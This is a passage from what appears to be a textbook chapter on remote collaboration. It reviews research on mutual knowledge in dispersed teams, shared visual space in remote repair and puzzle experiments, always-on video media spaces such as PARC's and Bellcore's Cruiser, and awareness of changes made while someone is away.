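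Research on group discussion suggests why people so rarely do that. Stasser and his colleagues found that groups meeting face to face dwell on what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows. Part of the reason is that a fact known to more people is more likely to come up. If anyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all six members has an 88% chance of being mentioned, a fact known to two has a 51% chance, and a fact known to one has a 30% chance. Even when somebody mentions a little-known fact, it makes less impression on the others because it is new to them. Stasser's experiments use what psychologists call hidden profiles, in which the group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that different members hold. Cramton suggests that facts about a team's local circumstances go unshared in the same way, such as the dates of Virginia's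 spring break, which only the pair in Virginia knew.

Communicating by computer seems to add to this bias. In three experiments that Cramton reviews, groups that typed to each other in real time shared less information than groups that met in person, and their discussion was more biased towards what everyone already knew. In a fourth, Warkentin and colleagues (1997) gave dispersed groups three weeks of asynchronous discussion and groups in a room 25 minutes. The dispersed groups still shared less of what only one member knew, but the difference was not statistically significant. Extra time may therefore help, but in all four experiments the researchers supplied the relevant facts, whereas Cramton's students first had to realise that a holiday was relevant.

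Blame then spread from individuals to whole sites. Students described pairs at other sites as "lackadaisical" or "aggressive", or said they had an "inferiority complex". Once a team had split, its subgroups tended to withhold information from each other, which further reduced their mutual knowledge and gave them more to quarrel about.

### Does the account hold up?

In Cramton's team-by-team ratings, the teams with the most serious information failures were not consistently the ones that split, as they should have been if missing information led directly to hostility. Unevenly distributed information was serious in five of the seven teams with hostile coalitions, but also in four of the six without them. Failures to communicate context were serious in three of the seven and four of the six, and uncertainty about silence in three teams in each group. Speed of access is the exception, since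 the three teams where it was serious all had strong coalitions, but with so few teams that could easily be chance. Cramton also found no clear relation between the failures and the teams' grades.

Cramton concludes that how people took the failures mattered a good deal. Team 26 had as bad a start as any. Because of errors in email addresses, four members voted for a project idea that the George Mason pair had never received, while a proposal from George Mason bounced back undelivered. Both George Mason students were annoyed, but one wrote that "An initial phase of confusion is to be expected" in such teams. The team stayed courteous and earned the second-highest average grade with only 65 emails. This fits Cramton's explanation, but the courtesy could also have come from having reasonable partners. The same person judged both the failures and the hostility, so the two sets of ratings aren't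 independent.

The evidence about blame is also one-sided. George Mason students wrote all 26 analysis papers, for their own teacher. The Portuguese and Canadian students appear only through their emails and chats, so we don't have their private explanations, which may have been just as harsh. Cramton proposes that people make personal attributions more often about remote partners than about local ones, but she did not count either, although every student had both kinds of partner. As she acknowledges, she did not study any teams that worked in one place. She also started from episodes in which something had gone wrong. Her study is good evidence of how people misread one another, but much weaker evidence of how often distance is the cause.

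The students were also unusual in that they had no video, paid for their own phone calls, and did not expect to work together again. Shared channels now prevent most of the address errors that did so much damage in the 1990s, but their members can still misread silence or forget to mention a local deadline.

### What later field studies found

If Cramton is right, teams should do better when their members know one another's circumstances. Hinds and Mortensen (2005), in *Understanding Conflict in Geographically Distributed Teams*, tested something close to this with 43 teams in a large multinational company, 22 in one place and 21 dispersed. The dispersed teams reported more conflict over the work and more personal conflict. The gap in conflict over the work was smaller where members shared more context, meaning similar tools, information and ways of working, and the gap in personal conflict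 was smaller where they identified more strongly with the team. Spontaneous communication reduced both gaps, and Hinds and Mortensen argue that it helps people notice a conflict and deal with it early.

These are correlations, and they may arise partly because colleagues who like each other chat more. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Conflict and Shared Identity in Geographically Distributed Teams*, also gives reason for caution because it found no significant difference in conflict between dispersed teams and those in one place. Within the dispersed teams, however, a shared identity was associated with less conflict over the work. The later study found that it was also associated with less personal conflict.

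Teams can also develop their own solutions to the problem. In *Navigating the mutual knowledge problem*, Koppman and Gupta (2014) compared two matched product development teams over ten months, one working side by side and one distributed. They report that the workers dealt successfully with the lack of mutual knowledge through practices that emerged as they worked. Cramton's students may not have had time to develop such practices in their seven weeks.

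A year before Cramton's paper, Gary and Judith Olson argued more broadly in *Distance Matters* (2000) that remote work succeeds when people already have common ground, have loosely coupled tasks, and are ready to collaborate and to use the technology. They expected distance to keep mattering even as the technology improved. In *Does Distance Still Matter?* (2014), Bjørn and colleagues reassessed this argument using four ethnographic studies of global software development. They agreed about common ground but not about coupling, because in their cases people with closely dependent tasks put in the extra effort needed to coordinate. On this view, the colleagues most likely to misread each other may be those who depend on each other enough for a mistake to matter but too little to be in regular contact.

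The largest body of evidence comes from Microsoft, which sent its staff home in March 2020. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, by Yang, Holtz and colleagues, compares employees who moved home then with those who had already worked from home. Any change in the existing remote workers' habits after March must have come from something other than the move, such as closed schools. Subtracting that change from the change among former office workers gives an estimate of the effect of remote work. The estimate assumes that the pandemic affected both groups alike. Researchers can support this assumption by checking that the two groups' habits had moved in parallel before March, but they cannot prove it.

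A study of the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 employees in the United States over the first half of 2020 found that remote work cut the share of collaboration time people spent with contacts outside their own group by about a quarter. People added fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones. They spent 5% fewer hours in meetings and calls overall, but more in unscheduled calls, and they sent more emails and instant messages. Many of the effects came as much from colleagues working remotely as from working remotely oneself, so someone who returns to the office while their team stays at home recovers only part of what was lost.

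Yang and colleagues believe that the shift towards writing may have made complex information harder to convey, but they base this on earlier research. They did not measure misunderstanding, only who communicated with whom and by what means. Their results do bear on one part of Cramton's account, because groups that talk less have fewer chances to learn each other's circumstances, and communication fell most between people who already had the least shared context. The rise in unscheduled calls also suggests that remote workers replaced some of the spontaneous contact that Hinds and Mortensen found useful.

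More communication is not enough by itself. *Experienced teammates increase productivity in remote work*, a study of a fully remote Japanese company, found that employees produced more when their teammates had been at the company longer, with the largest gain among newcomers. Neither the volume of communication nor working with highly productive colleagues brought a comparable gain. The study explains that experienced people know who knows what and can tell a newcomer whom to ask, though it did not observe those exchanges. It measured output rather than misunderstanding, but the result agrees with Cramton's ratings. Three of her teams earned average grades of 90 or more without forming hostile coalitions, and they exchanged 61 to 95 emails each. Three others also averaged 90 or more but formed hostile coalitions, and they exchanged 125 to 159 each.

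## How much does it help to see the same thing while working?

Cramton's students had almost only written words to go on. People who work apart can do better if they talk while looking at the same work, for example by sharing a screen during a call or pointing a camera at a broken machine. This common view of the task is called a shared visual space.

In the 1970s, the Communications Study Group at British Telecom and Alphonse Chapanis's laboratory in the United States compared people who described objects, pictures or directions over a voice link with people who could also see each other. Both groups concluded that sight was unimportant for this kind of talk, but they had mainly tested whether people needed to see each other. Later researchers pointed the camera at the work instead. In 1993, Gaver and colleagues found that people working on a shared object spent most of their time looking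 at the video of the object, not at each other's faces.

### Guiding a bicycle repair from a distance

To test how much it helps to see the work, researchers often pair a worker with a helper. The worker does a physical task, and the helper gives advice but can't touch anything. The researchers vary what the helper can see, then compare how fast the pairs work, how well they do the job and what they say to each other.

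Kraut, Fussell and Siegel (2003) describe two experiments in *Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks*. In the first, 60 students did bicycle repairs, such as attaching the saddle, using an online manual shown on a tiny screen in front of one eye. Some worked alone, and others could also talk to a bicycle repair expert in another place. For some of the pairs, a small camera on the worker's head showed the expert roughly what the worker was facing.

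Repairs took an average of 7.5 minutes with a remote expert's help and 16.5 minutes without it, and they earned 79% of the available quality points instead of 51%. *Collaboration in Performance of Physical Tasks* (Kraut, Miller and Siegel, 1996) reported this gain from remote help. Video made no measurable difference to the number of repairs, their speed or their quality.

Video did change the conversation. Workers described what they were holding or had just finished more often without it. With video, experts offered more unrequested advice and clarified their instructions more often. They also followed workers' descriptions of the bicycle with help 56% of the time with video and 42% without it. An expert who can see the brake doesn't need a description of it, so he has reason to take one as a request for help.

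The second experiment added pairs who worked side by side. Each of 25 workers did one repair next to a helper, one over a voice link with video, and one over a voice link alone. Fussell, Kraut and Siegel (2000) first reported the comparison in *Coordination of Communication*.

| | Side by side | Voice and video | Voice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per repair | 9 min | 13 min | 13 min |
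| Average number of utterances | 80 | 138 | 123 |

The two remote conditions did not differ significantly on either measure. Working side by side gave the pairs a better view and also let the helper point at the parts, so the four minutes they saved can't be attributed to the view alone.

The transcripts suggest that the video didn't help because helpers couldn't use it to point. Many workers didn't know what a derailleur was (the front one moves the chain between the front rings). A helper beside the worker could identify it by gesturing and saying "this thing". Over the voice link, one helper called it the piece with the other half of the clamp on it, and the worker answered, "I'm confused." Over video, a worker could hold a part up to the camera and ask, "That?", but the helper couldn't point back. One helper complained, "If I could point to it, it's right there."

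The camera also caused problems. It showed only part of the scene, so it often missed things on the worktable or the far side of the bicycle, and it sometimes slipped on the worker's head. Partners therefore spent time working out what the helper could see. When one worker held up a warped part and said, "Look at this," the helper replied, "Look at what?" Questions such as "Do you see that?" were more common over video than in the other two conditions. Kraut and colleagues suggest that the time workers spent aiming the camera may have cancelled out the time they saved by using shorter descriptions.

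### How a visible action replaces words

The bicycle experiments did not settle whether video failed because sight matters little or because the camera gave a poor view. In *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2004) used a computer puzzle instead, so that they could control the view exactly. The helper could see the finished puzzle, made of four coloured blocks, and gave the worker directions. The worker couldn't see the solution and had to choose the right four blocks from eight and arrange them. The program could show the helper the worker's arrangement immediately, after a delay or not at all.

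Twelve pairs solved 24 puzzles each. They averaged 52 seconds per puzzle when the helper had an immediate view of the work and 77 seconds when the helper had no view. A view of the work can therefore save about a third of the time when it is clear, complete and takes no effort to aim.

*Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2013) includes transcripts that show how talk gets shorter when the helper can see the work area. The pieces were tartan, which made them hard to describe. In one exchange where the helper had this view, the helper described a piece with grey lines on top and brown lines on the left. The worker moved the correct piece into the work area without speaking, and the helper immediately explained where it should go. Once it was in place, the helper said "yeah perfect", asked for a small adjustment and started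 on the next piece.

In another exchange, the helper had no view and described a piece with light blue stripes at the sides and royal blue up the middle. The worker asked whether it had just one royal blue stripe, found the piece and said, "I got it," but the helper kept describing it. As Gergle and colleagues point out, "I got it" could mean that the worker understood or that he had found the piece. He had to repeat the phrase before the helper told him where to put the piece, and afterwards he had to announce that he was done.

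The first helper learned from one silent move that the worker had understood the description, had found the piece and was ready for the next instruction. The move took the worker no extra effort, because she had to make it anyway. It began as consequential communication, but once the worker knows that the helper is watching, she can also use it as her answer.

The worker has to know whether the helper can see her work. Before each set of puzzles in the 2004 experiment, the researchers told both partners whether the helper would have a view. Allowing for the time taken, people used more than twice as many words when the helper had no view as when the helper had an immediate one. The workers' own screens looked the same throughout, but their talk changed more than the helpers' because they were adjusting to what their partners could see.

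Seeing an action replaces some spoken confirmation, but not all of it. When the helper could see their work, workers made fewer remarks to show that they had understood. The total number of remarks confirming that a move was right or wrong stayed about the same, but who made them changed. Workers made most of them when the helper had no immediate view, while helpers with an immediate view made nearly as many as workers did.

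Clark and Krych saw the same effect in 2004 in pairs building simple Lego models. When the person giving directions could see the model, pairs spent about 15% less time checking that they had understood each other. People giving directions also changed what they were saying mid-sentence when they saw their partner reach for the wrong piece or make a mistake.

### Two uses for one view

Seeing the same work helps partners in two ways. First, they can see the state of the task, so they know what to do next. For instance, a nurse who sees a surgeon nick an artery can prepare the materials to close it before the surgeon asks. Second, they can see whether they have been understood, which helps with grounding. A teacher who sees from a pupil's sums that the pupil misunderstood an explanation can rephrase it.

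One glance usually serves both purposes. In their 2013 paper, Gergle and colleagues tried to separate them by damaging the view in different ways.

To disrupt grounding, they flipped and rotated the helper's picture, so that the helper's "left" was no longer the worker's left. They changed the target picture in the same way, so the helper could still compare the two and see how much of the puzzle was finished. To make the state of the task harder to follow, they shrank the helper's view to the area of four pieces or just one. The helper could still see the piece under discussion but not the whole arrangement.

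| Experiment | What the helper saw | Average seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation (32 pairs) | Same orientation as the worker | 37.1 |
| Rotation | Flipped and rotated | 85.9 |
| Size (24 pairs) | Whole work area | 54.5 |
| Size | Area of four pieces | 59.1 |
| Size | Area of one piece | 67.6 |
| Size | Nothing | 92.4 |

The pairs' talk supports the distinction. With rotated views, they used fewer phrases such as "to the right of it" but did not make more remarks about progress, such as "ready for the next one?" One helper gave up on directions and steered the worker by saying "keep going" seven times in a row. With smaller views, pairs used spatial phrases about as often as before but made more remarks about progress, and one helper asked the worker to "pan across" the puzzle so that they could check it.

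The researchers rotated the target as well as the view, so a helper who said "left" would have misled the worker even over a telephone. The extra 49 seconds with rotation therefore show how much conflicting directions slowed the pairs, not how much a shared view contributes to grounding. The more informative result is that an immediate view saved more time when the pictures were rotated than when they matched, because the pairs needed to see each mistake to correct it.

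The experiment that varied the size of the view is a better guide to how much people need to see. A window the size of a single piece saved about two-thirds as much time as a full view. Gergle and colleagues interpret this to mean that, in their puzzle, a view helps more with grounding than with following progress. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two, because the small window also hid the neighbouring pieces, so partners had more trouble agreeing on names for positions as well as on what they had finished.

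Suppose Ines and Paul are on a call, each looking at the bus table on their own screen. If Paul has sorted the routes differently, "the third row" will mean one route to him and another to her, much as in the rotation experiment. If their tables match but Ines can see only two rows, she can follow each change Paul describes but cannot tell whether he has finished.

### Things that are hard to name

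A shared view helps more when the pieces are hard to describe. In the 2013 paper's first experiment, which closely followed the 2004 one, pairs without a view took much longer on tartans than on plain colours. With an immediate view, the difference almost disappeared and was no longer statistically significant. When her partner can see the pieces, a worker can move a tartan to show which one she means, whereas she can identify a red block just by saying "the red one".

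In the 2004 experiment, some pairs had blocks that slowly changed colour, so a description could be wrong a few seconds later. A shared view saved these pairs more time than it saved pairs whose blocks stayed the same. It did not save significantly more time on puzzles with overlapping pieces than on puzzles whose pieces only touched. Overlapping pieces slowed people down, but people could still describe them reliably. The benefit of a shared view seems to depend more on how well people can describe the objects than on how complicated the objects look.

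People who already share a precise vocabulary need less help with grounding. Air traffic controllers have one, partly because the rules require it, but they still need to see the state of the airspace to know when to hand over an aircraft. An architect and a client may be looking at a model that barely changes, but the client doesn't know the architect's words for its parts. Gergle and colleagues suggest that designers of a system for architects and clients put more effort into ways of pointing at things.

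A written record can make up for part of a missing view. In *Persistence Matters* (2004), Gergle, Millen and colleagues tested how much chat history should stay on screen while two people work closely together on a puzzle. A visible history helped most when the puzzles were hard to describe and the person giving instructions couldn't see the work. Partners who can't see the pieces can still look back at how they described them earlier.

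### When the picture arrives late

In a third of the puzzles in the 2004 experiment, the helper heard the worker's voice immediately but saw each change three seconds after the worker made it. Pairs took an average of 70 seconds on these puzzles, not significantly faster than the 77 seconds they took when the helper had no view. In the 2013 paper, the corresponding times were 69 and 75 seconds, and again the difference was not significant.

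A delayed picture does harm because the conversation continues in the meantime. Suppose a helper says, "a bit to the left," and the worker moves the piece. The helper still sees it in the old place and says "left" again, so the worker moves it too far. To avoid this, the helper has to wait three seconds after every instruction or ask the worker what happened, as they would with no picture.

In *The impact of delayed visual feedback on collaborative performance*, Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2006) varied the delay in what collaborators saw between 60 and 3,300 milliseconds. According to their 2013 summary, communication broke down when the delay exceeded 950 milliseconds. Delays in sound cause problems sooner, since Krauss and Bricker found in 1967 that a quarter-second delay in a voice link was enough to affect a conversation.

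The limit of about a second comes from one kind of puzzle, and it probably varies with how fast the work changes. Gergle and colleagues expect a delayed view to matter more in an online game, where the scene changes constantly, than in a discussion of an architectural model.

*Studying the Effect of Delay on Group Performance in Collaborative Editing* (2014) simulated network delay while groups worked on an artificial document-editing task. The groups' strategies affected the result at least as much as the delay did. The strategy that required close coordination usually worked better, but delay hurt it more. A group on a slow connection may therefore do better to divide up the document.

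Sending occasional still images is another way to save bandwidth, but it also slows people down. In half of the puzzles in the rotation experiment, the worker had to press a button to send the helper a picture of the work, much like someone sending a colleague screenshots during a call. Pairs averaged 73 seconds on these puzzles, compared with 50 seconds when the helper had a continuous view. Workers also sent more than twice as many pictures when the views didn't match, which suggests they were trying to make up for the misunderstandings.

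### From the puzzle to the repair shop

Both kinds of experiment use short, artificial tasks. The puzzle pairs were undergraduates who worked together for an hour or an hour and a half, and a puzzle usually took them about a minute. Colleagues who have worked together for months have had time to agree on names for the things they handle, so a shared view may help them less with grounding. Nearly all the pairs solved their puzzles correctly, so the experiments show how much time a shared view saves but provide very little evidence on whether it prevents mistakes, which may matter more on a real machine.

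The puzzle task also divides the work unusually neatly, because the helper has a picture of the correct answer and the worker only has to reproduce it. A mechanic advising someone about an unfamiliar fault has no such picture and has to look for evidence of what is wrong. Seeing the machine probably helps that mechanic more than the puzzle results suggest, but the experiments did not test this.

Gergle and colleagues reply that real tasks consist largely of the same two steps, identifying an object and then agreeing on where it goes or what to do with it. Their examples are repairing a transformer, building a Lego house and discussing a journal article with a distant co-author. The argument is convincing for the transformer and the Lego house but weaker for the article, because two authors can look at the same paragraph and still disagree about what it is for, and seeing the same text won't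 reveal that disagreement.

The bicycle experiments are more realistic but less controlled. The video competed with working side by side under a heavy handicap, and newer equipment can remove some of it. Kraut and colleagues ended their 2003 paper with four recommendations for designers:

- Show a wide area that includes the surroundings as well as the object.
- Make it clear to both partners what the other can see.
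- Let each partner see where the other is looking.
- Give the helper a way to point.

Hideaki Kuzuoka and his colleagues had already built systems that let a distant instructor point at objects with a remote-controlled laser. Augmented-reality headsets can similarly draw the helper's marks over the worker's view, so a helper today could circle the derailleur. However, helpers can only point at what they can see, and a camera on the worker's head shows them only what the worker is facing. In a 2003 robot-building experiment by Fussell, Setlock and Kraut, helpers gave better guidance with a wide-angle camera trained on the whole work area than with a camera on the worker's head. A program can also make the view follow the work automatically. In the puzzle experiment on the size of the view, a window that followed the worker's cursor helped more with tartan pieces than one that either partner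 had to move by hand.

Delay can also misplace marks drawn over live video. If the helper circles a bolt in an image that is a second old and the worker has since turned her head, the circle may appear around a different bolt, unless the system attaches the mark to the object.

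## Did always-on video links replace being in the same place?

A helper can circle a bolt on the screen only after somebody decides to make a call. People in the same building also learn from each other without deciding to, as Ines might have by hearing Paul groan at the bus company's website. They meet in hallways and chat before and after meetings, and Mackay (1999) observes that this helps them resolve problems before they become critical. To recover this informal contact for distant colleagues, researchers in the 1980s began linking offices and common rooms with cameras, screens and microphones that stayed on all day. They called the result a media space.

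### A common room in two cities

In the mid-1980s, Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) ran one of its laboratories at two sites 800 miles apart, in Palo Alto, California, and Portland, Oregon. *Media Spaces* (Bly, Harrison and Irwin, 1993) describes how the lab's members tried to remain a single group. In September 1985 they put a camera, a monitor and a speakerphone in the common area at each site and connected them by a data line and a phone line. They intended the link for meetings, but they had the line all day, so nobody had a reason to switch it off. At first, people used it mostly for chance encounters as they walked through.

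The laboratory later extended the link to eight offices in Palo Alto and six in Portland, with a switch that let each person choose which room to watch. People often kept the other site's common area on their office monitor. They rarely went more than a minute or two without hearing something from it, so they knew who was around without having to respond. Someone who wanted to be left alone could point the camera out of the window or put the lens cap on. The system didn't notify people when someone was watching, so the person on camera didn't have to be polite to the viewer.

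People arriving in the morning said hello to whoever was within earshot in either city. When they said good night, they could tell from the replies who was still there. The two sites often ate their weekly lunch together and held a joint Christmas party, where charades worked well but mingling was impossible.

*Evaluating Video as a Technology for Informal Communication* (Fish, Kraut and colleagues, 1992) reports that over 70% of the contact between the Palo Alto and Portland sites consisted of short, casual "drop-in" conversations, most of which would not have happened without the video link. Bly and colleagues add that people in Palo Alto felt more familiar with their colleagues in Portland than with many people in their own building. However, Bly and colleagues had helped to build the system and used it every day. The conditions were also favourable, with only about 20 users in an already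 close-knit laboratory that encouraged everyone to visit the other site twice a year. Fish and colleagues, who worked elsewhere, were less enthusiastic in summarising the participants' experience, and judged the link just barely good enough to sustain a shared culture and joint work.

### Pictures without conversation

Bly and colleagues thought background awareness was perhaps the link's most powerful use. PARC and its sister laboratory EuroPARC, in Cambridge, England, then tried Portholes, a program that offered little beyond this awareness. It showed each user small still pictures of offices and common areas at both laboratories, updated every few minutes. Users could start an email to a colleague from that person's picture. Still pictures needed far less network capacity than live video, and they suited two sites whose working days barely overlapped.

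Portholes had fifteen regular users in its first months. Eleven answered a questionnaire, and ten of them reported using it at least a few times a day. Users checked whether a colleague was in before walking over, and a student in Palo Alto felt that he knew people in Cambridge whom he had never met. Users also complained that the pictures were unreliable and that not much happened in them. All the users already had media space equipment in their offices, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how other office workers would have taken to it.

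EuroPARC had its own media space, RAVE, for the roughly thirty people in its building. According to *Spontaneous Interaction in Virtual Multimedia Space* (1992), the goal was to let people shift smoothly between peripheral awareness of each other and focused collaboration. A user could glance into someone's office through a few seconds of silent video, open a two-way connection to talk, or leave a connection open for months as an "office share".

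### Calls that people did not accept

VideoWindow, a 1990 system from Bellcore, the research company of the American regional telephone companies, linked two public areas with large projected images to encourage conversation between them. People did strike up unplanned conversations across it, but a brief sighting on the screen was less likely to lead to a longer conversation than one in person.

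Another Bellcore system, Cruiser, applied a similar idea at people's desks. Fish and colleagues gave it to 23 volunteers, 11 student interns and the 12 researchers who mentored them, for four weeks in the summer of 1990. A user could "cruise" to a colleague, which immediately opened sound and video at both ends. The connection closed after about three seconds unless one of the two chose to continue. A "glance" showed a picture for about a second, without sound. In an "autocruise", the software connected two users at random to imitate people passing in a corridor.

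Over 21 working days, 23 users attempted 1,295 calls. Five soon lost interest, and the other 18 made four or five calls a day, about as many as people make by telephone. Calls turned into conversations 54% of the time when the caller named a person and 18% of the time when the caller let the software pick someone. About 3% of the 236 autocruises became conversations, although people sometimes exchanged a greeting before the connection closed. When asked what they disliked most about Cruiser, 40% of users mentioned the autocruises.

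Fish and colleagues blame the abruptness of Cruiser's calls. Two people in a corridor can avoid each other's eyes and walk on without either rejecting the other. On Cruiser, a face filled the screen without warning, already at speaking distance and often with a ring, and letting the call lapse was plainly a rejection. As one user put it, "There is no half way with CRUISER." In the common areas at PARC, by contrast, people on their way to the coffee pot could look at the screen, say hello or just keep walking.

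Half of Cruiser calls lasted about a minute or less, and the most common length was under five seconds. Fish and colleagues asked users to compare a recent Cruiser conversation to a recent face-to-face one with the same partner.

| | Cruiser | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 3.9 min | 35.7 min |
| Reported on the status of work | 71% | 81% |
| Scheduled meetings or tasks | 48% | 19% |
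| Solved problems | 48% | 86% |
| Made decisions | 33% | 57% |

Only the differences in length and problem solving were statistically significant. Users said they mostly prepared for work over Cruiser and then did the work in person. One mentor called a student who was stuck on a program, talked with her for a while, and then walked to her office so they could look at her screen and printouts together.

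They could do this because everyone worked in the same building, so the table shows what people choose when a colleague is a short walk away. It doesn't show how useful Cruiser would have been to a group like PARC's, whose members had to fly to meet in person.

Some uses had no equivalent on the telephone. About a quarter of the calls that users started seem to have been for looking around, and glances were most common early in the morning, just after lunch and at weekends, when people were least sure who was in. Some mentors and students left their offices connected for hours while they worked separately. Others "ambushed" an absent colleague by opening a connection to the empty office and working until the person came back. Video calling also found regular users at Bellcore, where one system was serving about 125 people a day, according to *Video as a technology for informal communication*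 (Fish, Kraut and colleagues, 1993).

### Why a colleague on a screen was easy to ignore

Heath and Luff recorded pairs of colleagues whose offices were linked by video for a few weeks, and coined the phrase "disembodied conduct" for what they saw. In a room, a person who leans forward or raises a hand moves within the colleague's field of view and can see whether the colleague has noticed. Over video, the same movement is a small change in a small picture, which the colleague may not be facing. The person gesturing can't see how the movement looks at the other end, and so can't easily adjust it. Speakers therefore found that gestures and looks no longer worked as they usually do to get attention and manage turns.

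*Your Place or Mine?* (Dourish, Adler and colleagues, 1996) describes a case in which both people had their camera and monitor behind them, so neither could see the other while working, and they had considerable difficulty getting each other's attention. Heath and Luff argued that such asymmetries may also help some kinds of joint work, perhaps because a colleague who doesn't notice a wave can keep working.

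Groups had more trouble than pairs. On the link between Palo Alto and Portland, only one site could be heard at a time, and people learned to mime that they wanted to speak. Similar problems persisted even when equipment carried sound both ways at once. With one camera and one loudspeaker in each room, nobody could catch the eye of a single person at the other end or hold a side conversation. In *Speech Patterns in Video-Mediated Conversations*, Sellen (1992) tested a remedy that used several cameras, monitors and loudspeakers to keep some sense of who was looking at whom. She compared this system and a simpler one with meetings in one room, and found that people talked differently over video.

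The links also gave poor access to the work. On Cruiser, 90% of the users interviewed complained that they couldn't share the things they were talking about. PARC's researchers often pointed their cameras at paper or a whiteboard, but were never satisfied with only showing each other their work and wanted to draw on it together. A camera close enough to make the writing legible also cut off the people standing around it. Seeing a task isn't much use to a helper who can't point at it, as the bicycle repairs showed.

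Users couldn't always tell who was watching or listening. Cruiser had a strict rule that anyone who could see you was visible to you. But its cameras showed only part of a room, so someone could be sitting out of view, and people nearby could overhear the open speaker. Users rated Cruiser below the telephone for exchanging confidential information, at 2.7 against 3.5 on a five-point scale. PARC's users never agreed on whether a media space should have a rule like Cruiser's. Designers have since tried privacy controls and deliberately blurred video, but blurring doesn't show users who is standing beside the camera.

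### What two pairs learned over years

Dourish and colleagues object that most of this evidence comes from people who were new to the medium. The Cruiser trial lasted four weeks, and Heath and Luff's pairs were connected for about as long. By contrast, Dourish and Bellotti kept a link open between their EuroPARC offices almost continually for over three years, and Adler and Henderson did the same at PARC for nearly two.

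After two or three months with their video link, Dourish and Bellotti noticed that each of them had begun to look into the camera while listening, to give the speaker the impression of eye contact. Later they noticed that they had stopped. By then each could tell from the angle of the other's face when the other was looking at the screen, so the listener could show attention without seeming to make eye contact. Dourish and colleagues warn that designers who take face-to-face talk as the standard may spend a lot of money restoring eye contact for partners who already have the information they need.

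Pointing changed in a similar way. At first, when one partner asked the way to a shop, the other's hand gestures were wrong because he oriented them to the video equipment in his own office, and she was facing a different way in hers. In time they learned to point so that the image on the other screen pointed correctly, and one of them directed the other to a lost document on her own desk.

Dourish and Bellotti found the audio on their link more useful than the video. With the microphones always on, one of them could ask how to spell a name without looking up, and the other could just as easily answer or decline to. Each also heard what the other was doing. Their colleagues came to treat the two offices as one room, and the pair once returned from a meeting to find a person in each office, talking over the link. Bellotti eventually turned her whole office around so that Dourish could see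 out of her door into the corridor.

The always-on audio also misled or disturbed people. A colleague heard Bellotti's typing coming from Dourish's empty office and concluded that somebody had been using the office. A visitor who heard talking in Bellotti's office put off his visit because he assumed she was in a meeting. At PARC, one partner had to listen to the aerobics class next to the other's office. People who knew about a link could allow for these effects, so it worked best where everyone nearby had got used to it.

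Dourish and colleagues present these only as anecdotes from four people who worked on media spaces professionally. They looked for comparable cases in four other leading laboratories and gathered information on six long-term links, but none combined sound, private offices and years of use. Even in their own laboratories, only a few other pairs had kept such a link open, although the equipment had been available for years. So two people who want to share an office can learn to do it over video, but most of those who had the chance didn't want to. The conventions that pairs developed were also specific to them. A colleague who stopped at the door to talk would stand out of the camera's view, so the remote partner heard only a voice.

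### Coffee corners, lobbies and hybrid offices

Dourish and colleagues suggest that people took to the Portland link and not to the VideoWindow partly because of ownership. PARC's common areas belonged to one group with work in common, and its members carried the small cameras around and rearranged them as they pleased. The VideoWindow joined areas that did not belong to any particular group, and nobody was likely to tinker with its expensive equipment.

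Some later installations fit this explanation. Researchers at KTH in Stockholm linked the coffee corners of two laboratories, and *VideoCafé* (1999) describes how one early arrival would hear another unlocking his door across the link and feel less alone. It also reports that the two groups had no formal collaboration before the link and worked together on two major projects afterwards. They were in similar fields and had hoped for closer contact, so the link may only have hastened what they would have done anyway.

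*Social Catalysts*, an MIT thesis, found that the large video walls companies had begun to put in lobbies and kitchens had not met expectations. It mentions the lack of privacy, the difficulty of telling where people were looking, and the fear of appearing too social at work. People have that fear in any office kitchen, but a video wall adds viewers they can't fully see.

Heath, Luff and Sellen (1995), in *From Video-mediated Communication to Technologies for Collaboration*, had already concluded that the virtual workplace "has failed to achieve its early promise". They traced many of the problems to designers' limited understanding of collaborative work. Their judgement is fair if the promise was to replace the shared office, though Bly and colleagues say they never attempted that. Video also had more modest uses. *Bringing Media Spaces into the Real World* (1993) reports that people soon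 used video links alongside their telephones, faxes and email, and switched easily between them.

An ordinary laptop now carries sound both ways, connects a whole group and shares a screen, so the most common complaint from Cruiser's users has largely gone. People can leave a video call open all day, and a hybrid team can keep a screen in its meeting room for members at home.

The Microsoft study is the best large-scale evidence on modern tools, but it concerns remote work in general. Employees who moved home could call each other and share their screens, but they still lost contact with people outside their own groups. People have to think of somebody before they can call them, whereas the open common rooms at PARC brought together people who hadn't thought of each other. The study did not test whether an open link would have kept those outside contacts going, so the older trials are still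 the better guide on that question. They suggest that an open link could maintain contact in a group that already wants to stay together, but that strangers in two lobbies will mostly ignore it.

Newer equipment also doesn't help people who work at different times. PARC's researchers recorded meetings for people who had missed them, but found the recordings awkward to use from the other site. Even with a link open between their desks, Ines would have heard Paul groan at nine in the evening only if she had still been there.

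## What does a person need to know after time away?

When Ines opens the report the next morning, she can't see or hear Paul. People who work at different times get no consequential communication from each other, because only someone present can hear a groan or see a reaching hand. They have only feedthrough from the objects that changed and any messages they left each other. Ines also learns less from feedthrough than if she had been there, because she sees the finished table but not the change itself.

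Change awareness is the ability to track changes that others made to a shared document or workspace at another time. Tam and Greenberg (2006), in *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces*, describe a missed change in Canmore, a small town in Canada. The town's administrative office was negotiating a subdivision plan with developers, who added a gate at the main entrance in one of the many versions they sent back. The office approved that version without noticing the gate, and the town found out only after it was built. The town council said it would never have approved the plan had it known. The developers denied hiding the gate and said they had told a member of staff about it. The key staff had missed a visually small change in a complex drawing that contained many others.

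People may also stop checking for changes. Users of TeamWave Workplace, a commercial program, could leave documents in virtual rooms for colleagues to find later, but to learn whether anything had changed, people had to start the program, log in, go to the room and look around. Independent evaluators identified this as the program's main usability problem. People visited too seldom, missed changes when they did visit, and became reluctant to leave anything urgent in a room because they doubted that others would see it in time.

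### Six questions, three views

Gutwin and Greenberg's list of awareness elements includes little about the past. Tam and Greenberg extended it for people who have been away for hours, days or weeks. A returning person first asks whether anything has changed, and should be able to find out with very little effort. If something has, she may then ask where, who, what, how, when and why. She can ask about one object (an artifact-based view), one colleague (a person-based view), or a whole place, such as a document or a virtual room (a workspace-based view). The table below gives the answers for the bus report, as an all-knowing observer could have given them when Ines logged in.

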